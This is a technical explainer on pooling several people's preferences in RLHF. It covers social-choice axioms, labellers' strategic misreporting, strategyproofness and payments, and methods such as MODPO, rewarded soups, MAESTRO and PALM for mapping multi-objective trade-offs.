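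The Nash rule is Pareto optimal if some policy puts everyone above their zero point. Otherwise every product is zero and all policies tie. If each person's zero point is their worst return, adding a constant to someone's rewards doesn't change which policy the rule chooses.

Borda is Pareto optimal because a person's quantile always rises with their return. The integer programme that approximates Borda rounds returns down, so it can pick a dominated policy unless it breaks ties carefully.

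A policy in the veto core with tolerance $\varepsilon$ can fall short of Pareto optimality by more than $\varepsilon$, although Alamdari and colleagues claim otherwise. The tolerance is a share of the volume of policies, while the shortfall is measured in return. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the ten-person core contains a policy with returns (0.665, 0.44), although another policy gives everyone 0.025 more. The ten people can't block it because only 1.3% of policies are better for all of them, which is below the 2% tolerance. The algorithm of successive cuts never returns such a policy, since its last step picks the policy with the highest sum of returns among those that remain.

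Random dictatorship is Pareto optimal only after the dictator is drawn, because before the draw the weighted Nash policy is better for N and no worse for M.

### Do training losses have these properties?

In pooled RLHF, the loss function aggregates the labellers' preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test such losses against two properties in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality here requires that if every labeller prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the rewards follow that ranking.

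If a reward model can give each response any score, training ranks responses by Borda score. This ranking satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. In the six-to-four case, for example, the compromise c ranked above the majority's favourite.

Real reward models compute scores from features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest kind, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and assume each labeller's values have the same form. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss, and convex losses in general, can violate both properties even when every labeller's complete ranking is known. Their counterexample has three responses and a near-copy of each. A majority and a minority disagree about almost everything, but both prefer one near-copy to its original. The large disagreements almost entirely determine the fitted weights, which rank that near-copy below its original.

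In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) attribute the failure to a limited budget. In a numerical version of their example, a single labeller gives weight 0.5 to a first feature and 1 to a second.

| Response | Features | Value to the labeller | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| z | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

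The fit minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over weight vectors of length 1. The fitted weights are about 1.00 on the first feature and 0.06 on the second, because x differs from y and z mainly in the first. As a result, y ranks above z, although the only labeller prefers z.

With one labeller, the limit on the weights' length is artificial, because without it the weights could grow until the model predicted every comparison correctly. When labellers disagree, any large reward gap contradicts at least one of them, so the disagreement keeps the weights small.

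More flexible models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their construction for degree $d$ needs $d(d+1)+2$ carefully placed responses, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. These proofs show that failures can occur, but neither paper measures how often a trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

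Replacing the labels with majority choices restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can always respect unanimous preferences. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, has both properties. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that these rankings allow in first place, it picks the one with the most head-to-head majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. A series of small linear programmes finds the ranking.

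Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. They prove that, under some assumptions, ordinary training of linear rewards respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same amount. Even then, majority consistency can fail. Real comparison data are far less uniform, so the theorem mainly supports choosing which pairs to label.

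In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) replace the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps growing as a wrong prediction gets more confident, with losses that level off. They design one for the Copeland rule and another for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons.

The Kemeny loss works as claimed, but the proof for the Copeland loss shows only that it favours the majority's choice when a pair is considered alone. Summed over all pairs, the Copeland loss weights each pair by the size of its majority. With little smoothing and regularisation, this is the Kemeny criterion, so the two losses aim at the same ranking.

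An and colleagues also list the Bradley-Terry loss, majority-based rules and the linear Kemeny rule as Pareto optimal. This holds if each response can have any score, but Ge and colleagues show that all three can violate Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

Neither Pareto optimality nor majority consistency protects a minority. The majority ranking of the ten people is a, c, b, so a rule with majority consistency puts a first, and N gets nothing if the policy then maximises the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that many labellers rarely agree unanimously, and they consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

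### What can a false report gain?

Under max-min, a group can gain by understating how much it likes the compromise. Suppose M's members claim that c is worth 0.5 to them instead of 0.6. Answer c then seems to leave M worse off than N, so the policy gives answer a 9% of the time, which makes both groups' apparent returns 0.545. M's true return rises from 0.600 to 0.636, and N's falls from 0.600 to 0.545.

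If max-min protects individuals instead of groups, one member of M can cause this alone, because the policy serves whoever appears to be worst off. Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent this, because the false rewards already span that range.

Exaggerating too much backfires. M does best by claiming to value c at slightly more than 0.4, which gives M about 0.667 and N 0.5. If M claims less than 0.4, a coin flip between a and b seems better for the worst-off group than any use of c, and M's true return drops to 0.5. If both groups claim 0.45, the policy is the same coin flip, and everyone gets 0.5 instead of the 0.6 they would have gotten by being honest.

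False claims about c also pay under every other rule in the table except random dictatorship.

| Rule | False claim | Liars' true return | The others' return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | N claims 0.95 | 0 → 0.60 | 1 → 0.60 |
| Borda | N claims 0.95 | 0 → 0.60 | 1 → 0.60 |
| Nash, zero points at 0 | M claims 0.5 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.45 → 0.36 |
| 0.6-approval | M claims 0.5 | 0.60 → 1 | 0.60 → 0 |
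| Max-quantile | M claims 0.5 | 0.600 → 0.619 | 0.600 → 0.572 |
| Veto core, M's worst policy in it | M claims 0.5 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.46 |

The core is a set of policies, so the last row shows a policy at one end of it. Ianovski and Kondratev study this kind of manipulation for finite lists of candidates. They show that a pessimist, who judges a set of possible winners by its worst member, can find a profitable false ranking in polynomial time.

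Labellers express their values through comparisons, so they can misreport by answering as someone with different values would. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues model misreporting this way in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They prove that MaxMin-RLHF and Zhong and colleagues' version of the sum are both vulnerable to it, and that a single labeller who misreports can ruin the sum's result.

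In a version of their example, nine of ten labellers value response a at 1/9 each and b at 0, while the tenth values b at 0.01 and a at 0. Response b also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller claims to care about that feature as much as the method allows, b wins, and total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01. The misreport works only because the other nine use a small part of the permitted range. If everyone's rewards ran from 0 to 1, a would win by 9 to 1 whatever the tenth labeller claimed.

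### The price of strategyproofness

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that accepts every possible ranking and picks a single winner, with at least three options able to win, is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that with $k$ labellers, a strategyproof method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the highest possible welfare. In one case, each labeller has a different favourite, but they all share the same second choice. A dictatorship gives one person their favourite and the others almost nothing, even though the second choice would have given everybody almost as much as their own favourite.

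The proof is sound for deterministic methods. For randomised methods, it relies on a later theorem by Gibbard, which assumes that people can't gain by misreporting under any set of values consistent with their ranking. The proof establishes this for only one set of values per ranking. If the bound does hold, random dictatorship has the best worst case of any strategyproof rule when everyone's returns run from 0 to 1, because it guarantees $1/k$.

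Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule is strategyproof if and only if, for each person, it in effect chooses their favourite policy from a menu that depends only on the others' reports. Max-min fails this test because M's menu includes a policy worth almost 0.667 to M, but an honest report gets M the one worth 0.6. The test doesn't provide a description of all strategyproof rules, which Wojtowicz and colleagues note is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a finite list of options.

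### Voting query by query

A large family of rules is strategyproof for models that choose between two offered responses. People vote on each question separately, and a rule fixed in advance turns the votes into a probability for each response. An extra vote for a response must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the question.

Gibbard's theorems don't exclude these rules because the theorems apply when people can have any preferences at all, including wanting long answers to the first question only if the second gets a formal one. With linear preferences, a person's welfare is a sum over questions, so what they want on one question doesn't depend on the outcome of another, and voting for the response they prefer is always best for them.

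Random dictatorship belongs to this family but isn't always its best member. When each question offered two of the three answers, following a randomly chosen labeller gave M an average return of 0.67 and N 0.40. If the designer instead rules in advance that c beats a unless at least eight of the ten people vote for a, and settles the other pairs by majority, M gets 0.73 and N still gets 0.40. The designer has to choose c as the default without looking at the votes, or people would have a reason to vote dishonestly. The argument doesn't cover a chatbot that can write any of the three answers, because it no longer faces a series of separate yes-or-no questions.

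Pooled RLHF nearly belongs to the family. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it is equivalent to such a vote if labellers are perfectly consistent and the model answers with its fitted probabilities. But labellers who waver gain by always choosing the response they lean towards, and optimising the reward creates a further incentive to misreport. In the six-to-four case, honest comparisons lead to the compromise, c. If the six falsely claim to prefer b to c, then a wins 60% of its comparisons, b 50% and c 40%, and training moves to their favourite, a.

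### The median of fitted rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for labellers whose rewards are weighted sums of features:

1. Fit each labeller's weights separately, with a region of uncertainty around them.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Judge each policy by the lowest welfare that any median consistent with the uncertainty implies, and choose the best policy by that measure.

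Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates) assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently. The best policy then sets each feature to its highest or lowest level, depending on the sign of the median weight. If the median is negative, someone who wants more of that feature can only lower the median or leave it unchanged by misreporting. With exact weights, the method is therefore strategyproof, and it amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

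When the weights are estimated, errors can flip the sign of a median, so a labeller may gain slightly by misreporting. The gain is at most $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, up to constants and logarithms, for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small when labeller $i$'s comparisons cover every policy that the method might choose.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the chosen policy approaches the one with the highest total welfare as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The proof uses a lemma that the median approaches the mean for any distribution without heavy tails, which is false for lopsided distributions. For example, if 70% of labellers give length a weight of −0.2 and 30% give it a weight of 1, the mean weight is 0.16, so long answers give the highest total welfare. But the median is −0.2 however many labellers there are, so the method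 chooses short answers.

The bound also contains a term proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. With ten times as many labellers, each would need to supply a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

### Payments

Strategyproofness is much easier to achieve with payments, because a rule can charge people for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that several groups have designed such payments for RLHF, often by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. This mechanism maximises the sum of reported values and charges each participant the amount the others lose because that participant takes part.

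Suppose the ten people's rewards are in units of money, and M and N each act as one participant. If N falsely claims that c is worth 0.95 to each of its members, the policy moves from a to c. M's total falls from 7 to 4.2, so N has to pay 2.8. N's three members together gain only 1.8, so N no longer benefits from lying. Honest participants may also have to pay. When everybody is honest, the policy is a, and M owes 3 because without M the policy would have been b, which is worth 3 to N.

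Payments can make a rule strategyproof exactly when the rule is cyclically monotone, a condition that Jean-Charles Rochet found in 1987 and that An and Du (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Cyclic monotonicity implies that doubling all of a person's rewards never lowers their return. Max-min on raw rewards fails this condition, because doubling N's rewards cut N's return from 0.6 to 0.375, so no payments can make it strategyproof.

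Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many applications. Payments also require everyone to value responses in money, so a rich labeller would count for more than a poor one who cares just as much.

Designers of automated auctions often settle for approximate honesty. They train a neural network to set the allocation and the prices, and penalise regret, the most anybody could gain by misreporting. M's regret under max-min in the ten-person example is about 0.067. An and Du warn that regret estimates from training can be too low, because the training procedure may not find the best lie.

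## How do researchers map the trade-offs a language model can reach?

The sum, max-min and Nash rules each pick a point on the Pareto front, so a developer who has mapped the front can apply all three to the same map. The map also shows how much one person loses when another gains. In the ten-person example, M loses more for each further gain to N once the policy moves past c. Choosing weights without a map is hard. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, point out that someone may consider helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, train a model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and get behaviour they didn't intend.

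For a language model, researchers approximate the front by producing a limited number of models, measuring each one's returns and keeping the undominated results.

### Why weighted sums miss the edges

Researchers usually produce these models by varying the weights in a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose M has weight $w$ and N has weight $1-w$. Without a KL penalty, the best answer is b when $w$ is below 0.4, c when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a when it is above 0.6. A grid of eleven evenly spaced weights gives b four times, c once and a four times, with ties at 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted Nash policy, which answers a 25% of the time and c 75% of the time, is on the edge between a and c. It is optimal only at $w=0.6$, where it ties with every other policy on that edge.

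A developer can reach the points in between in two simple ways. One is to send a quarter of all conversations to the model that answers a and the rest to the model that answers c. The other is to replace the weighted sum with a weighted max-min objective, such as $\min(J_M/0.61,\ J_N/0.39)$, which is highest at the Nash point, where the two returns have the ratio 0.61 to 0.39. Other ratios lead to other points on the front. Qiu and colleagues favour an objective of this kind, known as Tchebycheff scalarisation.

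The KL penalty also solves the problem, because it rounds off the front. Subtracting the same penalty from everyone's return gives $J_i(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. These penalised returns are concave functions of the policy, so every Pareto-optimal combination of them maximises some weighted sum. The penalty also removes the ties, as with max-min. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer a probability of one third, raising M's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 moves the returns for M and N from (0.56, 0.56) to (0.75, 0.34) to (0.88, 0.17). These points are slightly inside the original front because the penalty keeps some probability on the answers that the weighted sum ranks lower.

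A weaker penalty brings the curve closer to the front but makes it harder to trace. With $\beta=0.01$, a weight of 0.589 gives almost exactly the Nash returns of (0.70, 0.45). But nearly all of the change from c to a happens between weights of 0.57 and 0.63, so an evenly spaced grid would mostly miss it. Das and Dennis pointed out in 1997 that evenly spread weights can give very unevenly spread points on the front.

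### A training run for each weight vector

The most direct method, multi-objective RLHF, chooses a list of weight vectors and trains a separate model for each one:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_k w_k\,J_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Other researchers use it as the standard of comparison, because no method can do better at a given weight vector if training is perfect. But it takes a lot of compute. In Lee, Cho and Park (2026), *Which Preferences to Train On?*, eleven runs with a 7-billion-parameter model took 102 GPU hours.

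Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the reinforcement learning but still needs a run for each weight vector. It makes the same substitution as ordinary DPO, except that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ now stands for the weighted sum $\sum_i w_ir_i$. Solving for one of the rewards, $r_k$, and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives

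$$\Pr(y_1\succ_k y_2)=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}-\sum_{i\ne k}w_i\big(r_i(y_1)-r_i(y_2)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

Training fits the policy to the comparisons for reward $k$, while reward models fitted beforehand supply the other rewards. For example, N's reward for b is 1 higher than for a. With equal weights on M and N, the last term adds this difference back, so the policy can fit M's preference for a over b without favouring a itself.

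### Combining finished models

A cheaper approach trains one model per reward and mixes them afterwards. Rewarded soups, proposed by Ramé and colleagues in 2023, averages the parameters:

$$\theta(w)=\sum_k w_k\,\theta^{(k)}.$$

Here $\theta^{(k)}$ are the parameters of the model trained on reward $k$ alone. Each new trade-off requires only averaging parameters, not another training run. The method works only if the averaged model still behaves sensibly, which tends to happen when all the models started from the same parameters and didn't move far from them. Small changes in parameters change a model's token scores roughly in proportion, so averaging the parameters roughly averages the scores, but this isn't guaranteed for larger changes.

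In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues (2025) responded by training each component on a skewed mixture of rewards instead of a single one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, changed the training data. They argue that merging fails because the components learn from comparisons on which the rewards disagree. For each comparison, they compute the gap $g_k$ between the preferred and rejected responses under each of $n$ reward models, after putting the rewards on a common scale. They then score the comparison by the cosine of the angle between these gaps and a vector of ones:

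$$\mathrm{VC}=\frac{\sum_k g_k}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that all the rewards favour the preferred response equally. With two rewards, a threshold of about 0.7 keeps only comparisons on which they agree. Components trained on the remaining data had much more similar parameters. On the Anthropic-HH dataset, merging ordinary components scored 1.62 for helpfulness and −0.01 for harmlessness, while merging filtered components scored 2.20 and 0.57. But a stricter filter shortened the front, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

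The filter would do much more harm if the rewards belonged to people in conflict. M and N disagree about all three pairs of answers in the ten-person example, so a threshold of 0.7 would remove every comparison. A threshold of 0.1 would keep only N's preference for c over a and M's preference for c over b. Neither group's favourite would win any of the remaining comparisons, and the front would shrink towards c. The filter suits objectives that conflict by accident on some prompts, but not groups whose disagreement the map is meant to show.

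### Mixing models while they write

The third way to combine models leaves their parameters alone. In multi-objective decoding, published by Shi and colleagues in 2024, each component model computes probabilities for the next token, and the system picks a token $t$ with probability

$$\pi(t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \prod_k \pi_k(t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_k},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If we multiplied the probabilities of whole responses in this way, the result would be exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum, as in MPO. Multiplying token by token is only an approximation.

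For example, two models might each write Y and stop half of the time, and otherwise start with X. After X, the first model writes 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and the second does the reverse. Y is the compromise because neither model avoids it. With equal weights, multiplying the probabilities of whole responses gives Y a probability of 62.5%. Mixing token by token gives it 50%, because the models agree on the first token's probabilities and disagree only after X.

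Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, extend this idea to training. Their method is called PRISM, but it has no connection with the PRISM dataset of people's chatbot ratings. It trains one "positive" policy $\pi_k^+$ per reward and a single "negative" policy $\pi^-$ that favours responses with a low score on any reward. The combined policy is

$$\pi^*\ \propto\ \frac{\prod_k(\pi_k^+)^{\alpha_k}}{(\pi^-)^{\gamma}},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1.$$

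All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix, so the system needs one set of parameters but one parallel computation for each policy. Liang and colleagues apply the formula to each token's scores and argue that the normalising constants cancel. As the example shows, applying it token by token is exact only for one-token responses.

On questions about helpfulness and safety, their method averaged 3.41 on one dataset against 3.26 for the best competitor, 3.65 against 3.53 on a second, and 5.61 against 5.57 on a third. The competitors all combined the rewards before training, by adding, multiplying or normalising them, so the experiment doesn't show that the method beats other ways of mixing policies. Raising the weight on one of three rewards from 0.25 to 0.55 improved that reward's own measure each time, but these tests cover only a small part of the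 possible weights.

### One model that takes the weights as input

A single model can also learn to produce the whole front if training shows it the desired trade-off. Rewards-in-Context, published by Yang and colleagues in 2024, writes the reward scores into the prompt and trains the model to reproduce responses that had those scores:

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)}\log\pi_\theta\big(y\mid x,\ r_1(x,y),\dots,r_K(x,y)\big).$$

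Users request high scores in the prompt. This involves no reinforcement learning, but someone has to translate a preference into target scores and know the range of each reward.

Conditional Language Policy, from the same year, keeps several copies of some of the model's parameters and blends them according to the weights, as rewarded soups does. The difference is that it trains the blend itself, on weights drawn at random from a distribution $p$:

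$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\sum_k w_k\,J_k(\pi_{\theta(w)})\Big].$$

Training then optimises intermediate trade-offs instead of leaving them as a by-product of averaging. The choice of $p$ matters, though. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed distributions over the weights for two pairs of objectives. The one that favoured balanced weights gave the best front for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness.

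Their answer is to let an adversary choose the distribution during training. The method, MAESTRO, states the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and solves

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_k w_k\,J_k(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid w))\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution over weight vectors. Training alternates between two steps. The adversary shifts the distribution towards the weights that the current model serves worst, and PPO then improves the model on weights drawn from it. The adversary judges a response by its rank within the batch on each objective, so an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate the adversary's choice.

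The trained model was asked which animals one can hunt for fun. It gave a list when the prompt put all the weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

The ten-person example shows a weakness of the minimax objective. With equal weights on M and N, no answer is worth more than 0.6, so no model's lowest weighted return can exceed 0.6. A model that ignores the weights and always answers c already reaches that limit. If the adversary could put all its probability on one weight vector, training would give the model no incentive to respond to the weights. The Dirichlet distribution always leaves some probability on other weights, so the model can gain by responding to the weights, but the gain is small when the distribution is narrow.

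### What to do when gradients conflict

All these methods except the decoding-time ones add up the rewards, or the updates they cause, at some stage. An update that helps one reward may hurt another, and the two can cancel. Multiple-gradient descent, an older technique that Li and colleagues applied to language models in 2025 under the name GAPO, looks for a direction that improves every objective at once. It takes the weighted average of the objectives' gradients with the smallest length,

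$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_k\lambda_k\nabla J_k(\theta)\Big\|^2,\qquad\lambda_k\ge0,\ \sum_k\lambda_k=1,$$

and follows it. The method stops when some average of the gradients is zero.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can stop too early, and the ten-person example supports this. Suppose the policy answers a and b equally often and hardly ever answers c. Answering a more often helps M exactly as much as it hurts N, and c is so rare that it barely affects either gradient. The gradients almost cancel, so training stalls with a return of 0.5 for each group, although c would give both 0.6.

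Their remedy, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), ignores some of the losses. Let $A^k$ be a response's advantage under objective $k$, positive if the response is better than the policy's average. If $A^k$ is negative while the other objectives have a combined advantage $S^{-k}\ge0$, the method multiplies the loss by

$$m^k=\frac{2}{1+e^{S^{-k}/\tau}}.$$

This factor is 1 when the others gain nothing and close to 0 when they gain a lot. Tan and colleagues intend the loss to be temporary, a way to pass through worse points to reach a better one.

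But the same rule can lead into the stall it was meant to escape. For example, M and N might have equal weights, with all three answers equally likely at the start and $\tau=0.05$, a setting that worked well in the experiments. Answer a has an advantage of 0.47 for M and −0.53 for N. The method removes almost all of N's loss, so a's total is about 0.23 instead of −0.03. Answer b gets the same total by symmetry, while c, which is slightly better than average for both groups, gets only 0.07. Small, exact updates without a KL penalty then remove c and settle on the coin flip between a and b. The convergence theorem assumes that the advantages shrink as training settles, but they don't shrink while the policy keeps mixing two answers that people disagree about. Tan and colleagues concede that the leniency could stay active for long periods and suggest phasing it out on a schedule.

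PLC does better in experiments than in this example. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, PLC averaged 7.49 out of 10 from a language model judge, against 7.03 for GAPO. Turning the leniency off made the trained model worse. In these experiments an answer can do well on both objectives, so the losses that the method ignores may have been small.

### Measuring a front with one number

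To compare methods, researchers need to reduce a whole front to a number. The usual choice is the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of returns the front covers. Pick a reference point that is worse than every model on every objective. For each model, draw the box whose opposite corners are the reference point and the model's returns. The hypervolume is the volume of all the boxes together, with overlaps counted once:

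$$\mathrm{HV}=\mathrm{vol}\Big(\bigcup_j\,[\,r_{\text{ref}},\,J(\pi_j)\,]\Big).$$

It rises when a model improves on any objective without losing on another, and when new models fill gaps in the front.

The result depends on the reference point. Lee and colleagues place it at the lowest return that any method got on each objective, minus a tenth of the range. Under this rule, if one method produces only answer c and another produces two models, a and b, the reference point is −0.1 for both groups, and c wins by 0.49 to 0.21. If a third method adds a useless model worth −1 to everybody, the reference point drops to −1.2. A more distant reference point favors extreme models over compromises, so the pair a and b now wins by 3.84 to 3.24. The unwanted answer d caused the same problem for other rules.

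Percentage gains in hypervolume can't be compared between papers. On the BeaverTails dataset, Tan and colleagues report a hypervolume about 32% above that of Rewards-in-Context, while Lee and colleagues' figures imply a 60% gain for MAESTRO. The two teams used different base models and compared against different methods, so the larger percentage doesn't show that MAESTRO is better.

### What the recent comparisons found

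Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four methods on BeaverTails, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. The hypervolumes are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Models kept | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | 9.48 | 6.98 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 20.1 |
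| Panacea | 1 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 9.0 |

Panacea (2024) is another single model that takes the objectives' weights through its architecture, and it trains on a fixed distribution of them. MAESTRO's lead on both pairs of objectives is several times the variation between seeds. On a summarisation task, MAESTRO had almost no lead, with a hypervolume of 1.48 against 1.47 for Bone Soups. The two objectives in that task, summary quality and faithfulness, hardly conflicted, so there was little trade-off to map.

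Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO also matched or beat the separate runs for each weight vector. Perfectly trained separate runs could not be beaten, so these were probably far from optimal, and the true front may be well outside every curve in the comparison.

MAESTRO also had the highest return at its worst-served weights, 0.76 against 0.41 for Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness, and the smallest gap between its best-served and worst-served weights. These two results are less informative than the hypervolume, because the model that always answers c would score perfectly on both measures in the ten-person example. Lee and colleagues give this warning about the gap. They also trained the model on one pair of objectives and then asked for the other pair. It covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did with the same prompts, which is better evidence that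 it responds to the weights.

Some methods' results don't carry over to new settings. Lee and colleagues got only a collapsed front from MO-ODPO, a 2025 competitor, although its developers had reported a wide one with a larger model and longer training. Lee and colleagues also rescored existing responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still did better than the other methods, but the front from Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that the method had fit quirks of the original reward models.

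Xu and colleagues compared methods on three objectives, helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Each row gives the average reward for one model.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Honest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded soups | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| MODPO | 2.61 | −1.58 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum of DPO losses | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| Trained on honesty alone | 1.46 | −0.85 | 3.80 | 1.47 |
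| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 | 2.39 |

The older methods did worse on this average than training on honesty alone, though the average depends on the scales of the three reward models. VC-Soup scored higher on honesty than the model trained only for it. That would be surprising if the objectives really conflicted, and it fits the idea that much of the apparent conflict comes from noisy comparisons.

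Almost all of these experiments trade off qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and humour, rather than different people's preferences, and they score the qualities with small reward models. The results can still help with aggregation if each person's reward is a weighted sum of the qualities, $R_i=\sum_k v_{ik}r_k$, as in *LoRe*. A weighted sum over people is then also a weighted sum over qualities, with weight $\sum_i w_iv_{ik}$ on quality $k$, so a map of the qualities covers every utilitarian policy for these people. This can fail when someone dislikes a quality, because a negative $v_{ik}$ can put the total outside the weights that the researchers tried. It also fails for disagreements that the chosen qualities don't describe.

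### How much does a single policy lose?

A developer who can deploy several models doesn't need to settle on one compromise. In the ten-person example, the best single policy gives people an average of 0.7, while two models, a for M and b for N, give everybody 1. The developer then has to decide how many models are enough.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues define a portfolio as a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every weight vector. If the only policy always answers c, the loss is largest when all the weight is on one group's reward, where c is worth 0.6, 40% below the best possible. A portfolio of a and b loses at most 17%, which happens at equal weights, where each is worth 0.5 and c would be worth 0.6. A portfolio of all three answers loses nothing.

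Their algorithm, PALM, builds such a portfolio in three stages:

1. Lay out a grid of weight vectors, spaced so that every possible vector has a close neighbour on the grid.
2. Train a model for a grid point only if the models trained so far can't be shown to be good enough for it.
3. Remove models that the others make redundant.

The second stage saves most of the computation. The best attainable weighted return is a convex function of the weights, so between two trained points it is never above the straight line joining their values. In the example, training at $w=1$, 0.5 and 0 gives best values of 1, 0.6 and 1. At $w=0.75$ the best value is therefore at most 0.8, and answer a gives 0.75. Across all weights, the largest gap between this upper limit and the return from the best of the three policies is 0.08, so with a tolerance of 0.08 the algorithm would stop after three training runs.

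With $d$ reward functions and exact optimisation, a portfolio that PALM finds has at most

$$d\Big(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)^{d-1}$$

policies. For every weight vector, one of them comes within a fraction $2\mu$ of the best value, apart from a further error that shrinks with $\mu$ and $\alpha$. For two rewards, $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is 556 policies, far too many to be informative. The experiments needed far fewer.

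| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Policies computed | Policies kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful, harmless and humorous chat | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer (answer quality) | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Portfolios of the same size at evenly spaced or random weights generally had larger worst-case gaps, with a few exceptions among small portfolios. This comparison favours PALM somewhat, because the other methods computed only the policies they kept. When Kim and colleagues gave the evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning, with a similar amount of computation, it still did worse in most cases. In one example with two safety rewards, the model trained at equal weights gave nearly the same answer as the model trained on one reward alone, so a third of the evenly spaced portfolio was redundant. PALM chose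 weights of 0.70 and 0.30 and got a distinct answer.

HelpSteer has 19 rewards, and the portfolio used four that overlapped little. The same five policies had only a moderate loss when tested on random weights over all 19. If people's disagreements also have a few main directions, a handful of models may cover most of them.

A portfolio built for weighted sums may not include a good policy for other rules. Kim and colleagues constructed separate portfolios for the p-means in an earlier paper. In the ten-person example, policies a and c are enough to reach at least 94% of the best possible value for every $p$ from minus infinity to 1.

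The general guarantee doesn't depend on the number of people. Let $\alpha$ now be the fraction of the best value that the portfolio must reach, and $\kappa$ the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The algorithm starts at a very low $p$, where the p-mean is almost the lowest return, and finds the best policy there. It keeps that policy while raising $p$, and adds a new one only after the best attainable value has grown by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The best value can grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$, so the portfolio has at most about $2\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$ policies. For $\kappa=100$ and $\alpha=0.6$, that is about 18 policies.

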